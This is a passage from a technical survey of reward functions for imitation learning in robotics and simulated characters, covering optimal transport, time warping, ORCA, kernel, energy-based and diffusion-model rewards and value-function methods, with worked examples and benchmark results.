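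The bound is useful only if it stays close to the true distance. Dadashi and colleagues found that it did in their experiments, but Papagiannis and Li (*Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances*, 2020) object that the error of a greedy plan is difficult to quantify. When Chang and colleagues used PWIL's greedy matching in their own method, its scores fell on all five bodies, by 1% on the ant and 45% on Half-Cheetah. The quality of the plan may not be the only reason, since a standard solver that searches for the exact optimum also lowered all five scores, by 1% to 34%.

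It is important that the holes can fill up. In one ablation, Dadashi and colleagues gave every hole unlimited capacity, so the reward measured only the distance to the nearest demonstrated state-action pair. An agent could then collect full reward by repeating a single demonstrated pair. Scores dropped significantly on Ant, Walker2d and Half-Cheetah.

With the full PWIL method, a simulated humanoid learned to run from one demonstration, of which the researchers kept only every twentieth step. It scored over 7,000, where 5,000 corresponds to standing. On several other bodies, PWIL learned more slowly than DAC. PWIL's performance also depended partly on the initial contents of the replay buffer. Before training, the researchers filled the buffer with expert state-action pairs labelled with the maximum reward, and leaving this out significantly hurt performance on the walker and the ant.

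PWIL's reward is always positive, so it has the same survival bias as −log(1 − D). In a door-opening task, this bias would encourage a robot hand to delay. The researchers ended the episode when the door opened and treated the ending as an absorbing state, as DAC does. The hand then learned to open the door consistently.

### More than one demonstration

PWIL pools the state-action pairs from all the demonstrations into a single target distribution. Suppose half the demonstrations pass a tree on the left and half on the right. If a learner copies the left-hand route perfectly, PWIL must still match half of the learner's state-action pairs to pairs from the right-hand route. The reward therefore penalizes a perfect copy of either route.

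Haldar and colleagues avoid this penalty by comparing the rollout with only the closest demonstration. Papagiannis and Li instead pair each rollout with a random demonstration, which keeps computation constant as demonstrations are added. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, describes another method that combines the demonstrations through a transport distance between several distributions at once. The method keeps the computation manageable by projecting the states onto random lines and averaging the distances. Transport on a line takes little computation because the best plan pairs the states in sorted order, as in the example, where 0, 1 and 4 go to 0, 3 and 7.

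### Why a reversed rollout can earn full reward

Now suppose the learner visits 7, 3 and 0, the demonstration in reverse. Each of its frames exactly matches a different demonstration frame, so the cost is zero and every frame earns the maximum reward. Shuffling the frames of a rollout shuffles the rows of the cost matrix and the optimal plan in the same way, so the total cost doesn't change.

*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to a real robot's task. The expert waits in one state for two steps and then moves to another. A learner that moves to the second state and immediately returns visits each state as often as the expert does, so it earns the same total reward despite ending in the wrong state.

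Matching transitions instead of single states takes some of the order into account. The demonstration on the line has the transitions 0→3 and 3→7, while the reversed rollout has 7→3 and 3→0. If we treat each transition as a point in a plane, the best plan now has an average distance of 4.95 instead of zero. Chang and colleagues use transitions for this reason. When they switched to single states, the score fell by 34% on Walker2d but changed by less than 1% on the other four bodies. The switch may have had little effect on most bodies because the states in these tasks include velocities, which already distinguish forward from backward movement.

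Camera images do not show velocity, so order is a greater concern for robots that learn from video. Fu and colleagues made two changes to the transport reward, which they call TemporalOT. The first averages the distance over short runs of consecutive frames:

Ĉ(t, t′) = [C(t, t′) + C(t+1, t′+1) + C(t+2, t′+2)] / 3.

Three consecutive frames of a reversed movement usually cannot match the demonstration perfectly, even though a single frame can. The other change is a mask that limits the transport plan to demonstration frames close to the same time step, so frames from the start of a rollout cannot be matched to the end of the demonstration.

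TemporalOT succeeded in an average of 61.1% of trials across nine simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with two demonstration videos per task and a goal that moved between episodes. The next-best method, which combines ordinary optimal transport with an automatic schedule for the discount factor, succeeded in 35.9%. A discriminator that compared transitions succeeded in 5.2%, and behaviour cloning in 2.5%. TemporalOT was the best imitation method on every task except pushing an object.

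The mask brings back part of the problem that alignment was meant to solve. Fu and colleagues assume that the learner moves at about the same speed as the expert. If the expert pauses for ten seconds before picking up a tool, a learner that picks it up immediately soon falls outside the window.

### Time warping and the reward for stalling

Dynamic time warping keeps the frames in order without assuming equal speed. It matches the first frames of the two recordings to each other and likewise the last, and in between the matching can never go backwards. Any number of learner frames can match the same demonstration frame. The alignment comes from a table filled in one cell at a time:

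W(t, t′) = C(t, t′) + min{ W(t−1, t′), W(t, t′−1), W(t−1, t′−1) }.

Each cell holds the lowest cost of aligning the two recordings up to that point.

*Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) uses time warping instead of optimal transport because its simulated animals must reproduce the order of the recorded movements. It combines the warping reward with one for touching a target. *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) applies time warping to robot models whose rollouts vary in length, so frame-by-frame matching would miss their similarity.

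Huey and colleagues point out that unlimited matching creates a new failure. Once the learner reaches an intermediate subgoal, it can stay there without penalty because each new frame can match the same part of the demonstration.

This can happen on the line if the demonstration is still 0, 3, 7 but the learner can move only one unit per step and has eight frames. A learner that walks from 0 to 7 has a warping cost of 6 because it passes through states that are not in the demonstration. A learner that stops at 3 also has a cost of 6. It avoids the total cost of 4 for travelling from 3 to 7, but its final frame has to match 7, which adds 4. With discounting, stopping is better because the penalty comes at the end.

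*ReGIL* (2026), which learns from a single demonstration, handles unproductive states differently. It finds the demonstration frames that look most like the current camera image and picks the latest of them. It then aligns the learner's recent history with the demonstration up to that frame. Choosing the latest match favors progress when several parts of a task look alike.

### ORCA and ordered coverage

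ORCA (ordered coverage alignment), the reward that Huey and colleagues propose, measures whether the learner has visited every demonstration frame in the right order, regardless of how long each took. It treats each demonstration frame j as a subgoal and converts distance into a score for reaching it:

P(t, j) = exp(−λ · C(t, j)).

The score is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by λ. A recursion then computes K(t, j), the degree to which the learner has covered subgoals 1 to j in order by time t:

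K(t, j) = max{ K(t−1, j), K(t, j−1) · P(t, j) }.

The learner either keeps the coverage it had a moment ago or improves on it by getting closer to subgoal j. Multiplying by K(t, j−1) means that reaching a subgoal counts for little if the learner skipped an earlier one. The reward at time t is

r(t) = K(t, N−1) · P(t, N),

which is high only while the learner is at the final subgoal, having covered all the others. Using K(t, N) alone would keep paying the learner after it had left the goal.

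Here are three eight-frame rollouts on the line, scored against the demonstration 0, 3, 7 with λ = 1:

| Rollout | Transport cost | Time-warping cost | Total ORCA reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks from 0 to 7 | 0.83 | 6 | 1.57 |
| Walks from 7 to 0 | 0.83 | 23 | 0.002 |
| Walks from 0 to 3 and stops | 1.67 | 6 | 0.09 |

Optimal transport cannot distinguish the forward walk from the reversed one, and dynamic time warping cannot distinguish the completed walk from one that stalls. ORCA gives the completed walk by far the highest reward.

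For the main test on ten Meta-World tasks, Huey and colleagues distorted the timing of the demonstrations by leaving the first fifth of each video at its original speed and making the rest five to ten times faster. More than half the frames in the altered videos therefore show the first fifth of the task. Transport rewards give every demonstration frame the same capacity, so they encourage the learner to spend more than half its time on that part.

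Each score is the time spent in a successful state divided by the expert's time in one. With distorted timing, ORCA averaged 0.50, compared with 0.11 for TemporalOT, the best of the methods that match individual frames. Plain transport scored 0.04 and time warping 0.01. All three did worse than a hand-written rule, which scored 0.16 by counting a subgoal as complete when the distance falls below a threshold and then moving on to the next.

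The other test used a simulated humanoid that had to raise or lower its arms without falling over, and the score was the number of successful steps out of 120. The paper's method scored 43.3, about three times the 14.67 that plain transport scored in the paper's full results. The paper reports a 6.6-fold improvement over the best frame-matching method, but it calculates this from TemporalOT's lower score of 6.55.

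ORCA normally starts from a policy trained with TemporalOT for half the steps. Without this pretraining, the policy can end up covering the subgoals only partially. In a task that requires pushing a bottle with a stick, for example, the arm pushed the bottle directly, because its starting position was close enough to the stick to earn some credit for the earlier subgoals. On the humanoid, the policy learned almost nothing useful from TemporalOT, and ORCA did better without the pretraining, scoring about 63.

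When the demonstrations kept their original timing, ORCA's lead was much smaller. It scored 0.57, against 0.47 for plain transport and 0.43 for TemporalOT. Without the initial training, ORCA scored only 0.33. TemporalOT did not beat plain transport here, whereas Fu and colleagues found a large gain. But Huey's team gave every frame-matching method TemporalOT's averaging over consecutive frames, so their plain transport already had one of TemporalOT's two improvements.

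ORCA is also strict because it multiplies scores. If the learner physically cannot reach one subgoal and its best score there is 0.1, its coverage of everything afterwards can't exceed 0.1. Small errors also accumulate, so a learner that scores 0.95 on each of 50 subgoals ends with a coverage of only 0.08. Huey and colleagues acknowledge that unreachable subgoals make the policy fail, and that the method depends on a good measure of distance between images.

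### Where the distance comes from

All these rewards depend on the cost matrix, and therefore on the choice of distance measure. With joint angles and velocities, the main problem is scale, because a fast-changing velocity can outweigh every angle. When Dadashi and colleagues stopped dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, performance dropped significantly on every body except the hopper.

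The shape of the distance function can also matter. Chang and colleagues use the square root of the Euclidean distance, which reduces the influence of very large differences. Replacing it with the Euclidean distance reduced performance by less than 5% on four bodies but by 23% on the humanoid.

Methods that use camera images usually pass each frame through a neural network and compare the resulting features. Fu and colleagues used ResNet50, a general-purpose image network, without any further training. Such a network may miss small details that decide whether the task succeeds. Huey and colleagues report that every method did poorly at pushing a small object in Meta-World, and they suspect the image features are the cause.

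For the door-opening task, Dadashi and colleagues trained their image network on the 25 human demonstrations themselves. The training aligns videos of the same task, so frames from the same stage of opening a door get similar features even when the door is in a different place.

For the humanoid, Huey's team found general-purpose features too noisy, so they trained a network to predict joint positions from an image, using 9,038 labelled images from the simulator. When the humanoid fell over, the network still predicted that it was upright, so the reward stayed high. The researchers added a second network to detect unfamiliar images and reduced the reward when it found one. They also added a separate reward for staying upright. The humanoid scores therefore depend on a good deal of engineering besides ORCA, and a real robot would not come with such labels.

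### Learning the distance with an adversary

Papagiannis and Li let an adversary choose the distance. In their method, Sinkhorn Imitation Learning (SIL), a network called the critic maps each state-action pair to a list of features, and the cost is one minus the cosine similarity between two lists. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy produces complete rollouts.
2. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds a coupling between each rollout and a demonstration, using the critic's current distances.
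3. The critic changes its features to increase the transport cost.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy to reduce that cost.

SIL is therefore both a transport method and an adversarial one. The Sinkhorn algorithm still matches the frames explicitly, but the critic, much like a discriminator, learns the features that best separate learner from expert. Unlike PWIL, SIL has the disadvantage of requiring an inner optimization.

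SIL performed about as well as GAIL and AIRL on four simulated bodies. Results on the humanoid varied more. With 16 demonstrations SIL scored 6,380, against 4,396 for AIRL and 496 for GAIL, but with 32 demonstrations GAIL did best.

The critic seemed essential in SIL's ablation. When a fixed cosine distance between raw state-action pairs replaced it, training was steadier but the learner failed to imitate, and the humanoid's score with 16 demonstrations fell to 505. With two demonstrations, the hopper trained on the fixed distance got closer to the expert by that distance than full SIL did (0.036 against 0.073), yet scored 265 instead of 3,377. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their size, so a small distance need not mean a similar movement.

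In contrast, Chang and colleagues found that adding SIL's adversarial distance to OOPS lowered its score on every body, by between 18% and 102%. Without it, OOPS scored at least 95% as high as the expert on four of the five bodies, using one demonstration and none of the expert's actions. A fixed cosine distance also worked reasonably well in OOPS, lowering the score by 10% or less on those four. The two teams used different reinforcement learning algorithms and inputs, and SIL trained for about 12 times as many steps, which may have given its critic time to become useful. Neither paper shows why the fixed distance failed in SIL, but OOPS shows that transport rewards can work without an adversary.

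Newer work continues to combine the two approaches. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) learns a Wasserstein-based reward with a discriminator. Over three runs per task, policies trained on this reward matched or outperformed policies trained on the task's true reward. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) uses transport to work out how recent stretches of the learner's motion should move towards the demonstrations. It then fits a single reward function to those paths, so the policy receives an ordinary learned reward instead of one computed from a coupling.

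### Adding a discriminator reward to a transport reward

*Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Inverse Dynamics Representations* keeps the two rewards separate and adds them together:

total reward = transport reward + η · discriminator reward,

where η sets the discriminator's weight. The transport reward compares the whole rollout with a demonstration. If it uses only the closest one, useful state-action pairs in the others go to waste. The discriminator compares individual pairs with all the demonstrations, and it also takes the actions into account, which the transport reward does not.

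Both rewards use features from the same image network. Another network is trained to predict the robot's action from the features of two consecutive images, which encourages the image network to keep information about movement and discard the background. The method, RILIR, is meant for cases where the learner's camera images differ from the expert's because of visual noise, hidden patches or a new background.

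The published formula for the discriminator reward is −log D, although the paper trains D to be high on expert data. The mismatch probably comes from mixing up the two labelling conventions, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign.

With randomly masked images, RILIR came within 5% of the expert on two robot-arm tasks and two locomotion tasks, well ahead of the alternatives. Its advantage appears mainly when the images differ, since nearly all the methods performed equally well on the two tasks tested with clean images.

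The researchers then tested the method with parts removed on two masked robot-arm tasks, Hammer and Drawer Close. Removing the discriminator reward mainly slowed learning, while removing the action-prediction objective worsened final performance. Both effects were larger on Drawer Close, the harder task. The researchers did not test the discriminator reward alone, so the results show that a discriminator can help a transport reward but not how much the transport reward contributes.

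## Matching the expert's distribution without an adversary

Discriminators and most transport rewards both compare the learner's visits with the expert's. Several methods make the same comparison without training a discriminator against the policy. Some compute the difference with a formula. Others fit a score to the expert's data once and freeze it, and still others train a value function directly on the demonstrations, without a separate reward.

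### Comparing average similarity

Generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL) replaces the discriminator with a kernel, a fixed function k(x, y) that equals 1 when two state-action pairs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It trains the policy to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which combines three averages:

MMD² = mean k(e, e′) + mean k(l, l′) − 2 · mean k(e, l),

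where e and e′ range over the expert's pairs and l and l′ over the learner's. With a suitable kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The reward for a pair x is its average similarity to the expert's data minus its average similarity to the learner's:

r(x) = mean k(x, e) − mean k(x, l).

On the line from the previous section, the expert visits 0, 3 and 7 and the learner visits 0, 4 and 1. With the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|), the rewards are:

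| State | Visited by | Similarity to expert | Similarity to learner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 0.35 | 0.46 | −0.11 |
| 1 | Learner | 0.17 | 0.47 | −0.30 |
| 3 | Expert | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 4 | Learner | 0.15 | 0.36 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Expert | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The learner gains most by moving its visit from state 1 to state 7, the state it most under-visits compared with the expert. State 0 has a negative reward, even though the expert and the learner each visit it once, because the learner's visit to state 1 gives it more visits than the expert near that end of the line. The average reward is 0.13 over the expert's states and −0.21 over the learner's. The difference, 0.34, is MMD².

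An engineer has to choose how quickly the kernel falls with distance. If it falls too quickly, only near-exact copies of expert pairs earn any reward, and if it falls too slowly, every reward is close to zero. A state at 20, far from both the expert and the learner, has a reward of almost exactly 0 here, which is higher than anything the learner currently earns. That reward turns negative only after the learner starts visiting the state. Computation also grows quickly with the amount of data. Scoring 10,000 learner pairs against each other and 1,000 expert pairs takes 110 million kernel evaluations per round.

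GMMIL trains no classifier, but it still has an implicit adversary. The MMD is the largest gap in average score between expert and learner that any function in a certain class can produce, and r(x) is the function that produces it, up to scale. GMMIL can therefore find this function in one calculation instead of many gradient steps. The reward still changes whenever the learner does. Swamy and colleagues derive a variant, AdRIL, that averages the learner's part of the reward over all rounds of training so far, so each new batch of rollouts changes the reward less than the last.

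Successor-feature matching uses a similar formula, with a list of features in place of a kernel. The reward is the dot product of a state's features with the expert's average features minus the learner's. A network predicts the discounted total of each feature from a given state onwards. These predictions, called successor features, let the method estimate the learner's averages from stored data instead of waiting for complete rollouts.

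### Fitting a score once

Random expert distillation (RED) begins with a network whose weights are random and never change. A second network learns to predict its outputs on the expert's state-action pairs. The prediction error should be small near the demonstrations and larger elsewhere, so the reward is

r(s, a) = exp(−α · error²).

RED estimates which state-action pairs the expert visits, but not how often it visits each one. In the earlier example with three state-action pairs, the expert visits A, B and C with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A second network that has learned all three perfectly gives each a reward of 1, so a learner that always chooses C earns as much as one that copies the expert.

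Frequencies do matter in energy-based imitation learning (EBIL), which Liu, He and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*. They write the expert's distribution as exp(−E(s, a))/Z, where the energy E is low for common pairs and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm has two separate stages:

1. A network learns E from the demonstrations alone.
2. Reinforcement learning trains the policy with an increasing linear function of −E as its reward, which stays fixed throughout.

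The first stage does not need to compute Z. It adds random noise of size σ to each expert pair x to get a corrupted pair y, then trains the network so that y − σ² · ∂E/∂y is as close as possible to x. After training, the slope of E points away from the data, so moving down the slope leads back towards it. Researchers call this denoising score matching, because the "score" in statistics is the slope of the log-probability.

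The second stage needs a bonus for randomness. Up to a constant, the rewards for A, B and C are the logarithms of the expert's frequencies: −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. A learner that matches the expert averages −0.90, which is lower than the −0.51 earned by always picking A. Adding the entropy of the learner's choices, which is 0.90 for the matching learner and 0 for the one that always picks A, raises the matching learner's total to 0 and leaves the other at −0.51. This total is the negative of the reverse KL divergence.

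This works exactly for actions in a single state. Across many states, the divergence also includes how widely the learner spreads its visits over states, which standard maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does not reward. The omission may explain a problem in an experiment by Liu and colleagues, where a simulated point had to follow a drawn path. When rewarded only for being in common states, the point moved back and forth near the start until they added a reward for moving along the path.

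*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) estimates the expert's density without an energy network. It converts states into points in a learned space and measures the logarithm of the distance from each learner point to its nearest expert points. Its objective is the cross-entropy between learner and expert, which is the reverse KL divergence without the entropy bonus. On its own, this objective favours staying where the expert's points are densest.

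### EBIL against adversarial methods

Liu and colleagues compared fixed scores with GAIL and GMMIL on simulated control tasks, using four demonstrations from deliberately mediocre experts. These are the scores on each task's true reward:

| Task | GAIL | GMMIL | RED | EBIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 300 | 417 | 140 | 472 | 1,515 |
| Hopper | 1,673 | 1,001 | 641 | 1,041 | 1,407 |
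| Walker2d | 329 | 1,586 | 641 | 2,335 | 2,637 |
| Swimmer | 24 | −1 | −4 | 58 | 122 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 327 | 4,245 | 6,400 | 8,988 | 6,129 |

EBIL had the highest score on every task except Hopper. But a score above the demonstrator's does not show closer imitation, so the pendulum result is weaker evidence than it seems.

With four demonstrations from strong experts, the adversarial methods did better than EBIL on Walker2d and Hopper. GAIL scored 4,093 on Walker2d and 3,118 on Hopper, while EBIL scored 3,027 and 2,402. EBIL did much better on a lunar-landing task, scoring 238, compared with −86 for GAIL and 255 for the expert.

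The two tests also scored different policies. The first used the policy at the end of training, and Liu and colleagues say GAIL had worked well on the pendulum before getting worse. The second used the best saved checkpoint, so a late collapse would not lower a method's score. Some of GAIL's improvement may therefore come from the scoring rule rather than the better demonstrations.

On some tasks, a half-trained energy network gave better results than a fully trained, more accurate one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, since a sharply fitted energy gives little guidance in states the expert rarely visited.

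### Why noise gives a useful slope

Adding more noise in the first stage addresses the same problem. Suppose the expert's trunk always stays within a degree of upright. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, the network almost never trains on leans of more than 4 or 5 degrees, so its output at 30 degrees is unreliable. If the standard deviation is 20 degrees, the network often trains on leans of around 30 degrees and learns that 29 degrees is better than 30. A walker that leans too far then gets more reward for each degree it recovers.

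A discriminator is not trained in regions that neither the expert nor the learner has visited. Diwan's thesis, *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2024), points out that a policy update can take the learner directly into such a region.

Too much noise hides detail. In the earlier tree example, suppose the expert passes one metre to the left or right of the tree. With noise of 0.5 metres, the blurred density is 3.7 times as high on either route as at the tree. With noise of 2 metres, the two routes merge into a single peak and the density is about 10% higher at the tree than on either route, so a learner trained only at that noise level would steer towards the tree.

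In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) learn energies for 50 noise levels, from 20 down to 0.01 in the units of their standardised motion features. They flip the sign so that high values mean expert-like transitions. Training starts at the largest noise level. The algorithm moves to the next smaller level when the average return has risen by a set percentage, and moves back if the return falls by a similar amount.

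In practice, NEAR uses one energy network for all 50 noise levels and divides its output by the noise level. Each move to a smaller noise level therefore multiplies the raw rewards by about 1.17 without changing which transitions score highest. NEAR then compares each reward with recent performance and passes the result through a tanh function, so the larger scale can still strengthen the learner's incentives. But the rescaling doesn't replace a smooth reward function with a more detailed one, which may be why switching noise levels barely affected walking or running. Switching did help with a crane pose, cutting the average pose error from 1.38 to 0.94.

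Switching also brings back a changing reward. Diwan and colleagues report that the return often drops after a switch at the smaller noise levels, and suggest gentler switching rules.

### NEAR compared with AMP

Diwan and colleagues trained NEAR and AMP, the motion discriminator, five times each on six kinds of movement. They measured pose error after time warping. The measure combines errors across the whole body, so the figures are larger than the per-joint errors in earlier sections:

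| Motion | Clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

The two methods were equally accurate on walking and running, and AMP was more accurate on the other four motions. Its advantage was largest on the two single-clip motions. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to model the expert's whole distribution, which is hard to do from one clip, whereas a discriminator only has to classify. NEAR's results also varied more between runs on every motion except the spin kick, so learning the reward in advance did not make the results more predictable here.

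NEAR's smoothness was closer to the expert's than AMP's was on four of the six motions, according to a measure based on the frequencies in the body's path. NEAR also walked at 1.25 metres per second, close to the expert's 1.31, while AMP walked at 1.87.

When the character also had to reach a target, NEAR earned a higher task return than AMP both walking (2.75 against 2.23) and running (1.74 against −0.15). On a task that added a punch at the end, AMP's return was slightly higher (3.85 against 3.60) and much more consistent.

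### What a frozen score misses

Freezing the score removes two corrections that a discriminator makes. The first maintains coverage by lowering the score of a pair the learner chooses too often, as happened to A in the three-pair example. Once frozen, A's score stays the highest however often the learner chooses A, so only an entropy bonus stops the learner from ignoring B and C.

The second concerns mistakes in the score itself. Suppose a network wrongly gives a high score to a walker that crouches and vibrates. Once the walker starts doing this, a discriminator receives thousands of vibrating crouches labelled as the learner's and learns to score them lower, while a frozen network keeps scoring them highly. Liu and colleagues offer a related explanation for EBIL's weaker results on Hopper and Walker2d: adversarial methods keep refining their model of the data during training, while score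 matching learns only from the original dataset.

A frozen discriminator works much worse than a frozen noise-trained score. In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained AMP normally, froze its discriminator and used it to train new policies on the same task. The discriminator's accuracy fell during training, a sign that the policies were exploiting its errors. Across 12 walking styles, a separate classifier recognised the intended style 96% of the time with ordinary AMP but only 21% with the frozen discriminator.

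### A diffusion model as a fixed reward

SMP (score-matching motion priors) uses a frozen diffusion model as its reward. A diffusion model learns to generate data by removing noise, and SMP's model learns from windows of ten motion-capture frames. To score the character's latest ten frames, the algorithm:

1. adds random noise ε to the frames;
2. asks the model to predict the noise, which gives ε̂;
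3. repeats this at three fixed noise levels;
4. averages the squared errors and converts them to a reward, exp(−w · average of ‖ε̂ − ε‖²).

The model predicts the noise well when the underlying movement resembles its training clips. Unlike a diffusion model used as a discriminator, it is never trained on the learner's movements. The reward divides the errors at each noise level by a running average, so its scale can still drift a little.

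When Mu and colleagues scored each window at one random noise level instead of several, the position error on a backflip rose from 6.9 cm to 19.5 cm, and the character tended to stand still or fall backwards. Using only high noise levels raised the cartwheel error from 4.3 cm to 17.2 cm, which is consistent with heavy noise hiding detail. Removing the running average had a larger effect on the backflip, raising its error to 27.9 cm.

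On six single-clip motions, SMP and AMP had the same average error, 4.6 cm after time warping. SMP was better at running, and AMP was better at the spin kick and backflip. AMP with a frozen discriminator averaged 24.6 cm, and SMILING, an earlier score-matching method, averaged 9.2 cm.

SMP had a clearer advantage when the character also had a task. With a prior trained on running clips, the returns, scaled from 0 to 1, were:

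| Task | No motion reward | AMP | Frozen AMP | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Reaching a location | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Dodgeball | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

In dodgeball, the character had less than half a second to avoid a ball. It learned to jump and dodge with SMP, although the clips showed only running. AMP did worse on steering than a policy with no motion reward, which suggests that its style reward interfered with the task. Mu and colleagues weighted AMP's style and task rewards equally, as the AMP paper had, so different weights might have narrowed the gap.

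A fixed prior also has practical advantages. One SMP model trained on 20 hours of motion in 100 styles could supply a reward for each style, whereas AMP needed a new discriminator and the original clips each time. The model's predictions for the arms in one style could also be combined with those for the legs in another. The same model generates starting poses for training episodes, so the recordings are no longer needed. However, SMP requires more computation. Training for one task and style took 11.5 hours, compared with 6.2 for AMP.

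Mu and colleagues acknowledge that SMP is prone to mode collapse, particularly with large datasets, which is consistent with the coverage problem above. They suggest specifying more precisely which skill the model should score. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) partly does this by adding an adapter to SMP that makes its reward depend on context.

### Distance to the nearest recorded pose

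A simpler fixed score is computed from one pose at a time and ignores motion. In *Pose Distance Fields for Humanoid Robots*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict how far any pose of a Unitree G1 robot is from the nearest pose in a large collection. The distance is the sum of the differences in the robot's 29 joint angles. The 300 million training examples include recorded poses, noisy copies and blends of two poses, so the network also learns about unrecorded poses.

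The reward is 1 for poses at least as close to the collection as the reference motion's farthest frame. Beyond that distance, it falls until the distance reaches a fixed limit. Gu and colleagues add this reward to an existing imitation reward with a weight of 0.2. Their comparison with AMP keeps the discriminator, so it shows what a pose prior adds but doesn't test whether the prior can replace an adversary.

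They trained each version on six motions with 800 million samples and three random seeds. Success means staying on track for 80% of the episode:

| Motion | Samples to success, AMP (millions) | With pose prior (millions) | Position error, AMP (cm) | With pose prior (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 92 | 66 | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| Run | 105 | 88 | 60.1 | 59.3 |
| Jump | 323 | 197 | 18.9 | 16.3 |
| Spinkick | 184 | 162 | 31.9 | 31.6 |
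| Cartwheel | 240 | 210 | 45.5 | 39.9 |
| Sideflip | 393 | 345 | 32.7 | 33.6 |

The prior reduced the samples needed by 12% to 39% and left accuracy mostly unchanged. The saving for the cartwheel is uncertain because results varied widely between seeds.

The prior helped more when Gu and colleagues added it to ADD, the method that trains a discriminator on tracking errors. ADD failed on a backflip and a double-kong vault in all three runs without the prior, but learned both with it. On a simpler vault, the prior cut the samples needed from 389 million to 122 million. However, a policy trained to track many motions ended up slightly less accurate with the prior. Turning the prior off after the first third of training gave the lowest joint errors, though the body's position in the world was still less accurate than with ADD alone.

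A pose contains no information about speed or the order of poses, so a robot frozen in a plausible pose receives the full pose reward. Gu and colleagues report that their method can suffer mode collapse, as AMP does, and propose adding velocities and accelerations to the prior.

### Folding the reward into a value function

Reinforcement learning usually uses rewards to learn a value function Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), ValueDICE and IQ-Learn train this function, or a similar one, without first learning a reward model.

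SQIL, the simplest of these methods, puts the demonstrations and the learner's own experience in a replay buffer, gives every expert step a reward of 1 and every learner step a reward of 0, and runs an ordinary off-policy algorithm with an entropy bonus. The learner has an incentive to return to states where the expert's actions earned 1.

SQIL gives every expert step a reward of 1 and every learner step a reward of 0. If each training batch contains equal numbers of expert and learner steps, the average reward at a state-action pair is p/(p + q), where p and q are the pair's probability densities under the expert and the learner. This is the output of the best possible discriminator. The average reward for an expert-like action therefore falls towards 0.5 as the learner improves, even though the labels don't change. The rewards are also never negative, which creates a survival bias.

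ValueDICE starts from the reverse KL divergence. One way to write this divergence uses a function x(s, a) whose best value is log(q/p), the negative of AIRL's reward. Estimating its average over the learner's visits would normally require fresh rollouts. ValueDICE avoids this by writing x as a difference between successive values of another function, ν:

x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the current policy would choose in the next state. Over a rollout, these differences cancel as AIRL's shaping terms do, and only the value at the start remains. The objective becomes

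log E_expert[ exp(ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′)) ] − (1 − γ) · E_start[ ν(s₀, a₀) ].

Estimating this objective takes only the expert's transitions, some starting states and actions chosen by the policy, so the method can train on old data or even without interacting with the environment. But it is still a min-max problem, even without a discriminator, because ν is trained to lower the objective while the policy is trained to raise it.

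IQ-Learn removes one of the two players by algebra. In reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, the best policy for a given Q chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), and the value of a state is V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a). The reward that Q implies is then Q(s, a) − γV(s′). Substituting these into the adversarial objective leaves a single function to maximise:

E_expert[ φ(Q(s, a) − γV(s′)) ] − (1 − γ) · E_start[ V(s₀) ],

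where φ discourages extreme rewards. The first term raises the implied reward of the expert's actions, and the second stops Q from rising everywhere.

If φ leaves its input unchanged, the V terms cancel along the expert's trajectories and the objective becomes the average of log π(a|s) over the demonstrations, which is the behaviour cloning objective. The method takes account of where actions lead only because φ penalises extreme rewards.

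With few possible actions, a computer can evaluate V exactly, and IQ-Learn involves no adversarial game. A walker's torques are continuous, so the sum over actions becomes an integral with no simple formula. Implementations then train a separate policy network to approximate the best response to Q, alternating between updates to the policy and to Q.

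## How fast each kind of reward teaches

An imitation method can be called fast if it needs few environment steps, few demonstrations, few tuning runs or little computing time. Which of these matters most depends on the project. The robot arm that Haldar and colleagues used took about 100 steps a minute, so environment steps were the main limit. A simulator that runs thousands of bodies at once generates steps quickly, so computing time matters more.

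Most published comparisons measure learning speed in environment steps, and they usually test whole algorithms instead of rewards alone. A speed-up may therefore come from the reinforcement learning algorithm, behaviour cloning or better settings rather than the reward.

### Reusing old experience

On most standard simulated tasks, GAIL needs only 200 state-action pairs from four expert demonstrations. But Kostrikov and colleagues report that it can need up to 25 million environment steps, which would take the robot arm about 174 days without a break. In one comparison, replacing GAIL's original algorithm, TRPO, with PPO, which is also on-policy, cut the number of steps from 25 million to about 10 million.

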